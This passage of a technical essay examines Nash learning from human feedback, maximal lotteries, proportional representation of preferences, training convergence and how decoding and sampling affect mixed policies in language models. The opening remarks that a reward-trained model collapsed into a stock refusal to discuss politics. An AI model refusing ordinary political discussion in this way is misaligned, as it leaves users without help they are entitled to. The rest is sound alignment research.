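| Leader and follower | 74% | 77% | 77% |

The reward-trained model had collapsed into a stock refusal to discuss politics, so sampling more answers from it did not help. The leader and follower did best, but their advantage over NLHF was small and did not clearly hold in larger models. At 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters, the follower's answers beat the NLHF model's 51% and 49% of the time, and the leader's did so only 38% and 36% of the time. The 3-billion-parameter leader was still improving when training stopped, so longer training might have narrowed the gap.

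## Whether the mixture represents disagreement, and whether to draw lots

NLHF's mixtures preserve minority preferences in some populations, and its supporters often defend it on those grounds. In other populations, the Nash policy ignores almost half of the people, or mixes responses in proportions that have little to do with how many people want each one.

### Mixtures follow cycles

Munos and colleagues illustrate the claim with three types of people, each of whom cares about only one pair of responses. Type 1 prefers y₂ to y₁, type 2 prefers y₁ to y₃, and type 3 prefers y₃ to y₂. Type 1 makes up 1/3 − ε of the population, and the other two types make up 1/3 + ε/2 each. RLHF without a penalty always gives y₁ if ε is slightly positive and y₂ if it is slightly negative. The Nash policy gives y₁ and y₂ with probability 1/3 + ε/2 each and y₃ with probability 1/3 − ε, so it stays close to uniform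 when the types are about equally common. Munos and colleagues consider this a better fit to the diversity of preferences.

The fit gets worse as the types become unequal. At ε = 0.3, type 1 is about 3% of the population and the other types are 48% each. Nobody outside type 1 prefers y₂ to anything, yet the Nash policy gives y₂ 48% of the time. It gives y₃ only 3% of the time, although everyone in type 3 prefers y₃ to y₂.

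Kim and colleagues give an example in which a share 1/2 + ε of the population prefers y₁ to y₂ and everyone else prefers y₂. However small ε is, RLHF and NLHF both always give y₁. The Nash policy is therefore pure even though the population is about as divided as it could be.

The number of groups doesn't explain the difference. Suppose that 35% of the town want the library most, 32% the pool and 33% the bus line, and that each person is indifferent between the other two. The library then beats the pool by 51.5% to 48.5% and the bus line by 51% to 49%, so the Nash policy always recommends it. If only people's views of their other two options change, so that the groups have the cyclic rankings of the original example, the Nash policy recommends the library, the pool and the bus line with probabilities 0.34, 0.30 and 0.36.

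Even in a cycle, the probabilities don't measure support. Let A, B and C be the shares of the town's three original groups, each below one half. By the formula for a cycle of three, the Nash policy recommends the library with probability A + B − C, the margin between the pool and the bus line. A person in group B, who ranks the library last, therefore raises its probability as much as a person in group A, who ranks it first. If the shares are 40%, 35% and 25%, and five percentage points move from group B to group A, the library's probability stays at 50%. The bus line's rises from 30% to 40%, although group A ranks it last.

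A mixture is still evidence of some disagreement. In a cycle of three majorities, anyone with a consistent ranking can agree with at most two, so at least one majority contains no more than two thirds of people. But disagreement without a cycle produces no mixture, which is why Shi and colleagues say only that mixing preserves diversity "at least partially".

### Giving each response its share of first choices

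Kim and colleagues propose a more direct standard, population-proportional alignment. Let w(y) be the share of people who rank y first. A method meets the standard if, for every population, there is some level α above zero such that

π(y) ≥ α w(y) for every response y.

At α = 1, each response gets exactly its share of first choices. RLHF and NLHF fail this standard at any level of α, because in the two-group example y₂ gets no probability although almost half of the population wants it. The same example proves that no method can meet the standard and also always give the Condorcet winner when one exists.

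A rule that social choice theorists call random dictatorship achieves α = 1. It picks a person at random and gives that person's favourite response. But no method can compute it from pairwise preference shares. Kim and colleagues show this with two populations:

| Ranking, best to worst | First population | Second population |
|---|---|---|
| y₁, y₂, y₃ | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| y₂, y₁, y₃ | 1/3 | – |
| y₃, y₁, y₂ | 1/3 | – |
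| y₃, y₂, y₁ | – | 1/3 |

In both populations, two thirds of people prefer y₁ to y₂, two thirds prefer y₁ to y₃, and two thirds prefer y₂ to y₃. Random dictatorship gives each response a probability of 1/3 in the first population, but in the second it gives y₁ 2/3, y₂ 0 and y₃ 1/3. A method that uses only the preference shares must treat the two populations alike. Developers could ask people directly for their favourite, but that works better for three town projects than for every text a model could write.

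The shares do limit how many people can rank a response first. Everyone who ranks y first prefers it to each alternative, so w(y) cannot exceed y's lowest preference share against any other response. Call this lowest share u(y). Kim and colleagues give each response a probability proportional to it:

π(y) = u(y) / Σ u(y').

Since u(y) is at least w(y), this policy achieves a level of at least 1/Σ u(y'). For both populations in the table, u is 2/3, 1/3 and 1/3, so the policy is (1/2, 1/4, 1/4). Its level is 3/4 in both. With two responses, the rule matches the population exactly, so a response that 51% of people prefer gets 51%. It also matches the town with groups of 40%, 35% and 25%, where the Nash policy gives 50%, 20% and 30%.

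The guarantee weakens as the number of responses grows. If every pair among M responses is tied, one response might be the favourite of half the population, and the data can't show which. Kim and colleagues prove that no method based on pairwise shares can then guarantee a level above 2/M.

The rule has two further problems when applied to language models. If the library recommendation comes in ten wordings that nobody can tell apart, each wording has a lowest share of 1/3, as do the pool and the bus line. The rule then recommends the library 83% of the time, whereas the Nash policy still recommends it a third of the time. Small error rates also add up across many bad answers. Suppose one answer is good, 1,000 are equally bad, and people pick a bad answer over the good one by mistake 5% of the time. The rule then gives the good answer less than 2% of the probability.

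Kim and colleagues also offer a sharper version, in which π(y) is proportional to u(y) exp(s·u(y)). At s = 0 this is the original rule. As s grows, the probability of giving the response with the highest u approaches 1. That response is the Condorcet winner when there is one.

They tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films and used it to train Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model. One training task asked for a favourite colour and used simulated preferences. The others used answers that GPT-4.1 wrote for two groups, an 80% majority and a 20% minority, which differed in expertise or style. The baseline for the language model was direct preference optimisation (DPO), a form of RLHF that doesn't train a separate reward model. Win rates are against a uniform policy for the films and against the original model for the language model tasks.

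| Task | Proportional rule: win rate | Level | Baseline: win rate | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 60% | 0.49 | 78% (RLHF) | 0 |
| Colours | 62% | 0.09 | 86% (DPO) | 0.00 |
| Expertise | 76% | 0.14 | 77% (DPO) | 0.13 |
| Style | 84% | 0.50 | 85% (DPO) | 0.38 |

NLHF had a win rate of 77% on the films and also a level of 0. The film and colour results show how much proportional representation can reduce popularity. On the tasks with two groups, the reduction was small, but the gain was small too. The rule should achieve a level of 1 there, and a level of 0.14 could mean that the minority's kind of answer appears only 3% of the time. Kim and colleagues attribute part of the problem to errors GPT-4.1 made when sorting answers into groups.

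### Why no simple payoff reaches a chosen target

Shi and colleagues prove that developers cannot make the Nash policy match the mixture they want by changing the preference game's payoffs, if those payoffs depend only on the kind of information that comparisons provide.

Let q be the target policy, which gives every response a nonzero probability. Under the Bradley–Terry model with the preference-matching policy as the target, the share of people who prefer yᵢ to yⱼ depends only on the ratio qᵢ/qⱼ. Shi and colleagues therefore consider a game in which two players each give a response. The payoff of yᵢ against yⱼ is f(qᵢ/qⱼ) for some smooth function f if the responses differ, and a constant C if they are the same. Neither f nor C may depend on q or on the number of responses, n. Shi and colleagues prove that no choice of f and C makes q the game's only optimal policy for every possible q.

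We can see why by working out what f would have to be. If q is the only optimal policy, it must earn the same payoff t against every response yⱼ:

Σ qᵢ f(qᵢ/qⱼ) + C qⱼ = t,

where the sum runs over the responses other than yⱼ. Now change the target by moving a little probability from y_b to y_a. The payoff against any other response yⱼ changes in proportion to g(q_a/qⱼ) − g(q_b/qⱼ), where g(x) = f(x) + x f'(x). The new target must also earn the same payoff against every response, so this difference cannot depend on qⱼ. In other words, multiplying both arguments of g by the same factor leaves the difference unchanged. The only smooth functions with this property have the form a log x + b. Since g is the derivative of x f(x), integrating gives

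f(x) = a log x + c + d/x

for some constants a, c and d. Substituting this into the first equation, the part that depends on qⱼ is

−a log qⱼ + (C − c + (n − 1)d) qⱼ.

This must be the same for every value of qⱼ, so a = 0 and C − c + (n − 1)d = 0. The second condition must hold for every n, so d = 0 and C = c. Every payoff is then the same constant, so every policy is optimal, not only the target.

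If the payoffs may depend on n, one solution is to set the first player's payoff to n − 1 when the two responses are the same and −qⱼ/qᵢ otherwise. The first player then gains only by giving the same response as its opponent, which has little to do with what people prefer. Developers would also need to know n, the number of possible responses, which for a language model is enormous and unknown. The theorem doesn't apply to Kim and colleagues' rule because that rule isn't the solution of a game of this kind.

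### The case for maximal lotteries

The best arguments for the Nash policy don't depend on proportional representation. Maura-Rivero and colleagues defend maximal lotteries by their axioms, the general properties that social choice theorists use to compare voting rules. Besides giving the Condorcet winning response when there is one and handling exact clones, maximal lotteries satisfy:

- **Reinforcement.** If a policy is optimal for each of two separate populations, it is optimal for the two combined. The combined margins are weighted averages of the separate ones, so an expected margin that is never negative in either population is never negative in both together.
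- **Participation.** Nobody can get a result they prefer by declining to take part.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives**, in a probabilistic sense. For example, removing a response that the Nash policy never gives leaves the policy optimal.

Arrow proved in 1950 that no rule for combining rankings into a collective ranking can meet a short list of reasonable conditions unless one person dictates the outcome. Maura-Rivero and colleagues cite Brandl and Brandt's result that maximal lotteries are the only probabilistic rule that meets the main conditions once they are restated for lotteries.

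A second argument concerns how well people do on average. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assume that each response has a utility between 0 and 1 for each person. A person's choice between two responses follows a Bradley–Terry model, with the difference in utility multiplied by a constant β. At β = 5, a person who values one response at 1 and the other at 0 chooses the better one 99.3% of the time. A method's distortion is the highest possible average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case over populations.

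Without a KL penalty, and with enough data, the distortion of NLHF is at most

(β/2) × (e^β + 1)/(e^β − 1).

This is 1.08 at β = 1 and 2.53 at β = 5, so at β = 5 the Nash policy achieves at least 39% of the best possible average utility.

The proof is short. If a person values two responses at u and v, let m(u − v) be the probability of choosing the first minus that of choosing the second. For differences between 0 and 1, the curve m is concave. It therefore lies below its tangent at zero, which has slope β/2, and above the straight line from zero to m(1). It follows that

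m(u − v) ≤ (β/2)u − m(1)v,

whichever of u and v is larger. Now average over people and over draws from the Nash policy, with the response of highest average utility as the opponent. The left side becomes the Nash policy's expected margin, which is never negative. So m(1) times the best average utility is at most β/2 times the Nash policy's average utility. Since m(1) = (e^β − 1)/(e^β + 1), this is the bound above.

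Gölz and colleagues also prove that if each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a lower distortion. For large β, RLHF has at least twice the distortion of NLHF even without a KL constraint. With a KL constraint, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially in β, while NLHF's guarantee still holds.

This guarantee covers pure Nash policies as well as mixed ones, so it is not in itself an argument for randomising. Because average utility is linear in the policy, a developer who knew everyone's utilities could always do as well with a single response. Randomising helps because comparisons reveal little about how strongly people feel. In the symmetric town example, suppose that group A cares very little about any project, while groups B and C value the bus line at almost 1 and the library at almost 0. A model that always recommends the library then achieves almost no average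 utility. By symmetry, the same could be true of whichever project the developers chose, and they could not tell from the comparisons. The uniform mixture recommends the best project a third of the time, so it always achieves at least a third of the best average utility.

The guarantee applies only to the population as a whole. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* replaces the single mixture with a policy that depends on which groups a user belongs to. On people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-served group had a distortion of 1.08 under this policy, compared with 1.28 under NLHF.

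### Support that backfires

Monotonicity is the axiom that a response should never lose probability because someone ranks it higher. Kim and colleagues list it among the properties that maximal lotteries lack and random dictatorship has. The formula for a cycle of three already showed that a response can lose probability when its support grows, and in the town one group's change of mind is enough. Start with these groups:

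| Share of people | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 25% | library, pool, bus line |
| 30% | pool, bus line, library |
| 35% | bus line, library, pool |
| 10% | pool, library, bus line |

The Nash policy recommends the library 37.5% of the time, the pool 37.5% and the bus line 25%. If the last group switches to putting the library first, the library and the pool each drop to 30% and the bus line rises to 40%.

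This gives people a reason to lie. If the last group really likes the library best, it does better by claiming to prefer the pool. A more extreme case, adapted from Kim and colleagues, is the town where 35% want the library, 32% the pool and 33% the bus line, and each group is indifferent between the other two. The Nash policy always recommends the library. If the bus line's supporters claim to prefer the pool to the library, they create a cycle, and the Nash policy recommends the bus line 91% of the time. Under Kim and colleagues' rule, a group with 33% of the population can never raise the chance of its favourite being recommended above 66.5%.

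How much this matters depends on who supplies the comparisons. Annotators who each judge a few random pairs have little chance to coordinate. In the film experiment, a group that misreported its preferences raised its favourite's probability by an average of 0.012 under NLHF, compared with 0.061 under RLHF. Failing monotonicity is a defect, but on this evidence it is not a reason to prefer RLHF.

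### Identical questions, different answers

Two residents who ask the model the same question may get different recommendations, and neither will know that the model drew lots. This may be harmless if they ask which project to support. It is harder to defend if they ask whether to appeal against a benefits decision, and the answers lead one to appeal and the other not to. Developers could draw once for each user and keep the result, so that nobody gets contradictory advice, but different users would still get different answers.

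Mixtures also make a model harder to test. If a policy gives a harmful response 1% of the time, there is a 37% chance that 100 test conversations won't include it, but about 10,000 of a million users would see it. Language models already sample their responses, so this problem exists anyway. But when the optimum is a mixture, the variation is part of the goal, and developers can't remove it by lowering the temperature without abandoning that goal.

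Questions with one correct answer are the clearest case against randomising. The probability of being right is linear in the policy, just as expected reward is, so the best policy is to give the answer most likely to be correct. The Nash policy does better here than proportional methods, because it always gives the correct answer if most people prefer it to each alternative. But if the correct answer forms a preference cycle with two mistaken ones, the Nash policy randomises over all three. And if most people share a misconception, the policy may always repeat that misconception. Preference shares alone don't distinguish a difference in taste from a factual error, so developers would need another way to decide which prompts call for a mixture.

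### What makes a lottery fair

Philosophers usually defend lotteries as a way to share something that can't be divided. The economist Peter Diamond argued in 1967 that if only one of two people can have a benefit, tossing a coin is better than giving it to one of them outright, because the toss gives both a fair chance. The philosopher John Broome has argued that fairness requires satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength. When claims are equal and only some can be met, a lottery gives each person an equal chance, which is a partial substitute for having the claim met.

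This argument supports drawing lots for the town's money, since the town can build only one project. It gives less support to drawing lots for a model's answers, because the model can recommend the library to one resident and the pool to another. If it knows what each of them wants, neither has to lose. The argument applies better when the model knows nothing about the user and has to choose a single response.

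Even then, equal claims call for equal chances, which favours random dictatorship over the Nash policy. Random dictatorship gives every person the same chance of deciding the answer. The Nash policy does so in the symmetric town, but not in general. When groups A, B and C make up 40%, 35% and 25% of the town, the Nash policy gives B its first choice 20% of the time and the smaller group C its first choice 30% of the time. The drawback of random dictatorship is that it never picks a compromise that nobody ranks first, even if everyone ranks it second.

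The political theorist Peter Stone has developed another defence of lotteries, that they keep bad reasons out of a decision. This fits the symmetric cycle well, because RLHF would choose one project there through chance events in training. If the lottery is open, a chance result at least isn't presented as a judgement. The defence is weaker if users don't know about the lottery.

### One response that sets out several views

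A model could instead describe all three projects and explain who might prefer each. Everyone would get the same answer, and nobody would depend on luck to see their own view in it. Halpern and colleagues note that two policies can have the same average utility even if one gives everyone a utility of 2 and the other gives half of people 3 and the rest 1. The even outcome scores higher on measures of welfare that put more weight on equality, so by those measures an overview can be better than a lottery with the same average.

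The preference game will select an overview if people like it enough. Suppose that each resident prefers a recommendation of their favourite project to the overview, and the overview to a recommendation of their least favourite. If a fraction r of each group also prefers the overview to a recommendation of their second choice, then (1 + r)/3 of all residents prefer the overview to any given recommendation. When r is above 1/2, the overview is the Condorcet winning response, and the Nash policy always gives it. When r is below 1/2, the overview loses to all three recommendations, and the Nash policy never gives it.

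An overview has an even better chance of winning when the population is almost evenly divided. If 51% of people prefer y₁ to y₂, and everyone prefers an overview of both positions to the answer they disagree with, the overview beats y₂. It also beats y₁ if more than about one in fifty of y₁'s supporters (1% of the population) prefer it to y₁. A pure Nash policy can therefore include the view of the 49%, which it would otherwise ignore. If the split is 80 to 20, the overview beats y₁ only if more than three in eight of the majority prefer it to their own side's answer.

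No published study appears to test whether annotators rank overviews this highly. Some may find an overview evasive when they asked for a recommendation. Winning a majority also doesn't make an overview appropriate. On a factual question, an answer that treats the truth and a popular error as two reasonable views could beat both the correct answer and the mistaken one.

Some requests, such as one for a short story, call for a single response rather than an overview of several. Halpern and colleagues suggest four ways to answer people who disagree: showing several answers together, writing a consensus statement, matching the answer to the user's stated preference, or sampling from a mixture of policies that reflect different preferences. They add that sampling can be particularly valuable in creative work, where it counters a model's tendency to give everyone the same few highly rated responses.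 The objections to unequal answers are also weaker in creative work, since two users who receive different stories have not received conflicting advice.

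## Whether trained models produce the mixture

Developers can know the optimal mixture and still have a model that doesn't produce it. Training may never settle on the mixture, and even if it does, the software that turns the model's probabilities into text can remove it.

### Why training can circle the optimum

The simplest way to train for the preference game is self-play, in which the model competes against its current self and responses that do well become more likely. In a standard version called multiplicative weights, each update is

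π_new(y) ∝ π_old(y) exp(η P(y beats π_old)),

where η is the step size. If the model mostly recommends the library, the bus line does best against it, so the bus line gains probability until the model mostly recommends that. Then the pool does best, and after the pool, the library again.

The policy also drifts away from the Nash policy π*. Assume that π* uses every response, so that every policy scores exactly 1/2 against it. If Z is the constant that makes the new probabilities add up to 1, taking logarithms of the update and averaging over π* gives

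KL(π*, π_new) − KL(π*, π_old) = log Z − η/2.

Z is the average of exp(η P(y beats π_old)) over responses drawn from π_old. P(y beats π_old) averages 1/2, because a policy scores 1/2 against itself. The average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average, so log Z is at least η/2, and the distance from π* never falls. With tiny steps the policy circles π*, and with larger ones it spirals outwards. But a Condorcet winning response scores above 1/2 against every other policy, so its probability keeps rising if the steps are small enough.

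The average of all the policies along the way does converge. If some response y kept beating them more than half the time, its probability would keep multiplying and would eventually exceed 1. Making this precise, the average policy π_avg after T updates satisfies

P(y beats π_avg) ≤ 1/2 + log(1/π₁(y))/(ηT) + η/8,

where π₁ is the initial policy. For a response that the initial model gives once in a million times, η = 0.08 and about 17,000 updates guarantee the average policy a share of 0.48. To use this average, developers would have to store every version of the model and pick one at random for each conversation. Munos and colleagues consider this too costly for large models.

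"Optimistic" updates are designed to make the latest policy converge by anticipating the opponent's next move. They count the latest scores twice and subtract the previous ones. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proves that the policy then approaches a Nash policy exponentially fast after an initial phase, provided that some Nash policy uses every response. This condition rarely holds for language models, because they can write nonsense that no Nash policy would use. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025) adds that the latest policy can converge arbitrarily slowly in the worst case.

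### Nash-MD and COMAL

Munos and colleagues' answer in 2023 was Nash-MD, which pulls the policy towards the reference model at every step:

1. Blend the current policy with the reference model, by multiplying π(y)^(1−ητ) by π_ref(y)^(ητ) and rescaling.
2. Find each response's preference share against this blend.
3. Multiply the blend's probability for each response by exp(η × share) and rescale.

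The pull towards the reference model counteracts the outward drift. With suitable step sizes, the KL divergence from the Nash policy of the penalised game is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)) after T steps. A smaller τ brings the penalised game closer to the original but loosens the bound. At τ = 0.01, it takes eight million steps to bring the bound down to 0.01.

Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues (2026), in *COMAL*, reach the original game's Nash policy by changing the reference model. Their method finds the Nash policy of the penalised game, makes this policy the new reference model, and repeats. Each round's result satisfies

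π_new(y) ∝ π_old(y) exp(P(y beats π_new)/τ).

This is the self-play update with a step size of 1/τ, except that it scores responses against the new policy instead of the old one. The same calculation as before now gives

KL(π*, π_new) − KL(π*, π_old) = (1/2 − P(π* beats π_new))/τ − KL(π_new, π_old).

The right-hand side is never positive, because π* scores at least 1/2 against every policy and a KL divergence is never negative. So no round can move the policy away from π*. The full convergence proof allows approximate solutions in each round, but it assumes that some Nash policy gives positive probability to every response the initial model can give.

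The paper tests this on a cycle of three responses, in which 90% prefer y₂ to y₁, 90% prefer y₃ to y₂, and 80% prefer y₁ to y₃. The only Nash policy is (4/11, 3/11, 4/11). If we solve each round exactly at τ = 0.1, starting from the paper's initial policy, the first three rounds give:

| | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ | Guaranteed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial policy | 0.200 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.360 |
| Round 1 | 0.275 | 0.280 | 0.445 | 0.471 |
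| Round 2 | 0.359 | 0.239 | 0.402 | 0.475 |
| Round 3 | 0.380 | 0.258 | 0.362 | 0.493 |
| Nash policy | 0.364 | 0.273 | 0.364 | 0.500 |

In the COMAL paper's experiment, only COMAL converged to the Nash policy. INPO stopped short of it, because a method that keeps the reference model fixed stops at the first round's policy. Three methods without a fixed reference model never settled on a policy. One of them, an iterated form of DPO, jumped between policies that almost always give a single response.

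These calculations use exact preference shares, but language models learn from samples, and sampling noise can also destroy a mixture. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves that when several responses are equally good, a policy trained without a KL penalty ends up giving only one of them if updates tend to reinforce whichever response is already more likely.

### Experiments with language models

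Researchers usually evaluate these methods by win rate, which can't show that a model has learned a mixture. In the symmetric town, a model that always recommends the library scores 1/2 against the Nash policy, as does every other model. Against an opponent that always recommends the pool, the library model scores 2/3, while the Nash policy scores 1/2. Training an opponent specifically to beat the model would be a more informative test. When there is a majority cycle and no Condorcet winning response, such an opponent can beat any pure policy, but not the Nash policy.

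Munos and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts and had PaLM 2, a large language model, judge the summaries. The best version of Nash-MD won 59.8% of comparisons against an RLHF model and 59.2% against a model trained by plain self-play. They caution that the comparison with RLHF isn't a fair test, because the two methods learned from different preference and reward models.

In the first version of their paper, Liu and colleagues tested Nash Rejection Sampling on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model. In the penalised game, the opponent's best reply to a policy π gives each response y a probability proportional to π_ref(y) exp(−P(π beats y)/τ). The method draws candidate responses from the reference model, keeps a selection meant to follow this distribution, and rewards the model for beating them. After training on 2,048 prompts, the model beat its base model on 60.55%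 of 512 test prompts. A model trained with ordinary reward maximisation beat the base model on 57.4%, and the Nash-trained model won 49.0% of direct comparisons with it. The standard error is about two percentage points, so the two methods performed about equally well.

The preferences in this experiment came from a single reward model, so they contained no cycles, and the best policy without a penalty would have given the same response to a prompt every time. The published algorithm also has its selection rule backwards. It should keep a candidate y with probability exp(−P(π beats y)/τ), which favours strong opponents, but it uses 1 − exp(−P(π beats y)/τ). At τ = 0.1, this rule would keep 99% of candidates that the model beats half the time, so the opponent would barely differ from the reference model.

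Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues trained two larger models on prompts from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. The table shows how often COMAL beat each alternative. IPO, like DPO, trains directly on comparisons.

| Opponent | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 90.4% | 90.7% |
| DPO | 78.6% | 79.5% |
| IPO | 78.4% | 78.6% |
| Iterated IPO | 60.2% | 56.9% |
| INPO | 64.2% | 57.9% |

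The preference model that supplied the training signal was also the judge. It was an equal mixture of two Bradley–Terry reward models, which can't contain a majority cycle. If y has a reward advantage over another response of a under one model and b under the other, its preference share is above 1/2 exactly when a + b is positive, so the response with the higher total reward always wins the majority. Apart from ties, every prompt therefore has a Condorcet winner, and COMAL's higher win rates show better optimisation towards a pure policy.

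Unequal weights would have allowed a real test. In the paper's example with weights of 60% and 40%, three responses form a cycle and the Nash policy is about (0.217, 0.566, 0.217). A further experiment with Qwen2-1.5B used a pairwise preference model, which can contain cycles. COMAL beat the best version of every alternative, but it beat INPO by only 51.3% to 48.7%. The reported measures, win rate and length, don't show whether the model learned to mix.

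*Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trains a model against several opponents at once to avoid overfitting to one. In one version the opponents are earlier copies of the model, and in another they are models trained with different reward models. If each player's payoff is the average rate at which its responses are preferred to the other players', the equilibrium where all players use one policy is the same as in the two-player game, so the extra opponents change the path of training but not its target mixture. The convergence guarantee covers only the average policy, and only when all players share the same preferences.

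The trained model was Gemma-2-9B-it, and GPT-5-mini judged its answers. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, the version with earlier copies scored 52.3%, compared with 48.0% for INPO and 45.6% for DPO. The scores were closer on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, at 57.3%, 56.1% and 54.4% respectively. A single reward model supplied the training signal for this version, so again there were no cycles, and the benchmarks measure quality rather than variety.

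*Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) uses a multiplayer game for a different purpose, to find a policy that performs better as the model gives more answers. It proves that the game has an equilibrium in which every player uses the same policy, but it may also have equilibria in which their policies differ.

### How decoding changes the mixture

Greedy decoding (temperature 0) picks the most likely token at each step, which makes any policy pure and may not even produce the most likely response. In the town where the three groups make up 35%, 32% and 33%, the Nash policy recommends the library, the pool and the bus line with probabilities 0.34, 0.30 and 0.36. If the answers are "Build a library", "Build a pool" and "Start a bus line", the first word is "Build" with probability 0.64. Greedy decoding therefore starts with "Build" and then chooses the library, although the bus line is the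 most likely recommendation. This lowers the guaranteed share from 0.5 to 0.35.

A low temperature can distort a mixture without removing it. At temperature T, the software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales. If the model recommends each project a third of the time at temperature 1, and the answers for the library and the pool both start with "Build", that word has probability 2/3. At temperature 0.5 this rises to 4/5, so the model recommends the library and the pool 40% of the time each and the bus line 20%. The shares change only because two of the answers start with the same word.

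Top-p sampling, another common setting, keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose total probability reaches a chosen threshold. If the three responses start with different tokens, a threshold of 0.95 would turn the earlier policy of (0.978, 0.011, 0.011) into a pure one.

If a service caches its first answer to a question and gives it to everyone who asks, each project still has the right chance of being the stored answer, but every user gets the same recommendation, as under a pure policy. Caching a separate answer for each user avoids this.

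Some systems draw several answers and return the most common. This helps when there is one correct answer, but it suppresses deliberate variety. If a policy gives three answers with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, a system that draws three times and breaks ties at random returns them 56%, 16% and 28% of the time. With 101 draws, it returns the first about 99% of the time.

### Comparing a model's answers with a Nash policy

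Researchers can test for a mixture by asking the same question in many separate conversations and counting the different answers. *UnpredictaBench* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) uses temperature 1 for such tests because this setting leaves the trained probabilities unchanged. A test of what users see would use the product's settings instead.

The next step is to group answers that make the same recommendation. For the town's question, a program could sort answers by project and put unclear ones in a separate category. Researchers then need the preference shares between these groups, averaged over the wordings the model uses. From those shares, they can compute a Nash policy by linear programming.

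The total variation distance, ½ Σ |p(y) − q(y)|, is a common measure of the gap between the observed frequencies p and the target q. It is 0 when they match and 1 when they have no answers in common. Even a perfect sampler rarely matches the target exactly. With 100 draws from an even mixture of three answers, its expected distance is about 0.056. *Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, 2026) therefore subtracts the distance expected from a perfect sampler.

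Researchers should also compute the lowest preference share that the observed frequencies achieve against any answer, because there may be several Nash policies, or the preference data may not determine the mixture precisely. If a model in the symmetric town recommends the library 60 times in 100, the pool 25 times and the bus line 15 times, its distance from the even mixture is 0.27. But its lowest share is 0.44, against the bus line, which is only 0.06 below the 0.5 that the even mixture guarantees.

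No published study appears to have compared a language model's answers with a Nash policy computed from human preferences in this way. Existing studies measure how varied models' answers are, or how well models follow a specified distribution.

### How varied the answers are

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to open-ended questions. The 50 most similar answers to each question came from about eight different models on average. If every model had its own distinctive style, all 50 would have come from the same model. Some answers from different models overlapped word for word.

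Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute the interpretation. The original paper's main example was that metaphors about time fall into two clusters. They did not find this pattern when they grouped the answers by what each one compared time to, or when they used several other methods. They also object to the paper's use of answers to unrelated questions as a baseline, because any two answers to the same question will be somewhat alike. Some similarity remained after they allowed for this, and they leave open whether the effect is real. They found that changing the prompt reliably increased variety.

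Other studies have tracked variety during training. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that the entropy of responses fell continuously during RLHF. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, entropy and the variety of word sequences fell together during reinforcement learning, with a rank correlation of 0.89. Entropy fell faster on prompts from the same field as the training data.

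None of these results shows that training missed the optimum. If most prompts have a Condorcet winning response, low variety is optimal in the preference game. Conversely, a model could show high variety by paraphrasing one recommendation.

### Models asked to randomise

A request for a random choice is easier to assess, because the right probabilities are known. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested a model 200 times on each kind of random choice. The model chose 42 in 78% of requests for a whole number from 1 to 100, and 7 in 97% of requests for a whole number from 1 to 10. It chose heads in 85% of coin flips. When told not to pick 42, it chose 37 in 52% of cases. Five other model families also favoured particular numbers, though not all favoured the same one.

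The wording of the request matters too. According to *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), when Kimi-K2.5 was asked for a random whole number from −10 to 10, its choices were nearly uniform in English but collapsed completely in Chinese. A model may therefore produce the right mixture for a question in one language but not in another.

Abaskohi and colleagues tested a wider range of tasks, such as simulating the number of faulty components in an inspection or shuffling a list. For each of 448 tasks, they drew 100 answers and tested statistically whether these could plausibly have come from the correct distribution. The test was lenient. A model failed a task only if correct sampling would produce so large a mismatch less than once in 10,000 times. GPT-5.4 passed 15.2% of tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 4.7%, while the far smaller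 Qwen-3.5-2B passed 17.7%. No model passed more than 40%. Letting models reason first helped somewhat. These models are older than the best current ones, but the results suggest that general ability doesn't guarantee good randomisation.

Arabi and colleagues trace the problem to the model's probabilities rather than to decoding. When they prompted Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to flip a coin that lands heads 0.5% of the time, it gave heads a probability of 67.8%. For most types of distribution, the model could state the right probabilities but not follow them. The best training-free fix removed only 19% of the error.

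Training worked better. A single score for a group of answers teaches the model nothing under their training method, because the method subtracts the group's average score and leaves zero for every answer. They therefore give each answer its own reward,

2(q(x) − f(x)),

where q(x) is the target probability of outcome x and f(x) is its frequency among the other answers in the group. Outcomes that are too rare earn a positive reward and outcomes that are too common earn a negative one. After one to three hours of training on a graphics processor, the probability of heads fell to 4.1%, which is much closer to the target but still eight times too high.

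A model that fails to flip a coin on request may still be able to learn a mixture from preference training, because a mixed policy requires only suitable token probabilities, not an instruction to randomise. But the coin experiments show that ordinary training often leaves these probabilities very uneven, and that developers can correct them if they know the target. For a question with a few clear answers, developers could compute the Nash policy and use it as q.

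An application could also make the random choice outside the model, by drawing the library, the pool or the bus line with the right probabilities and asking the model to write a recommendation for the one drawn. Each answer would then have exactly the intended chance, even at temperature 0.
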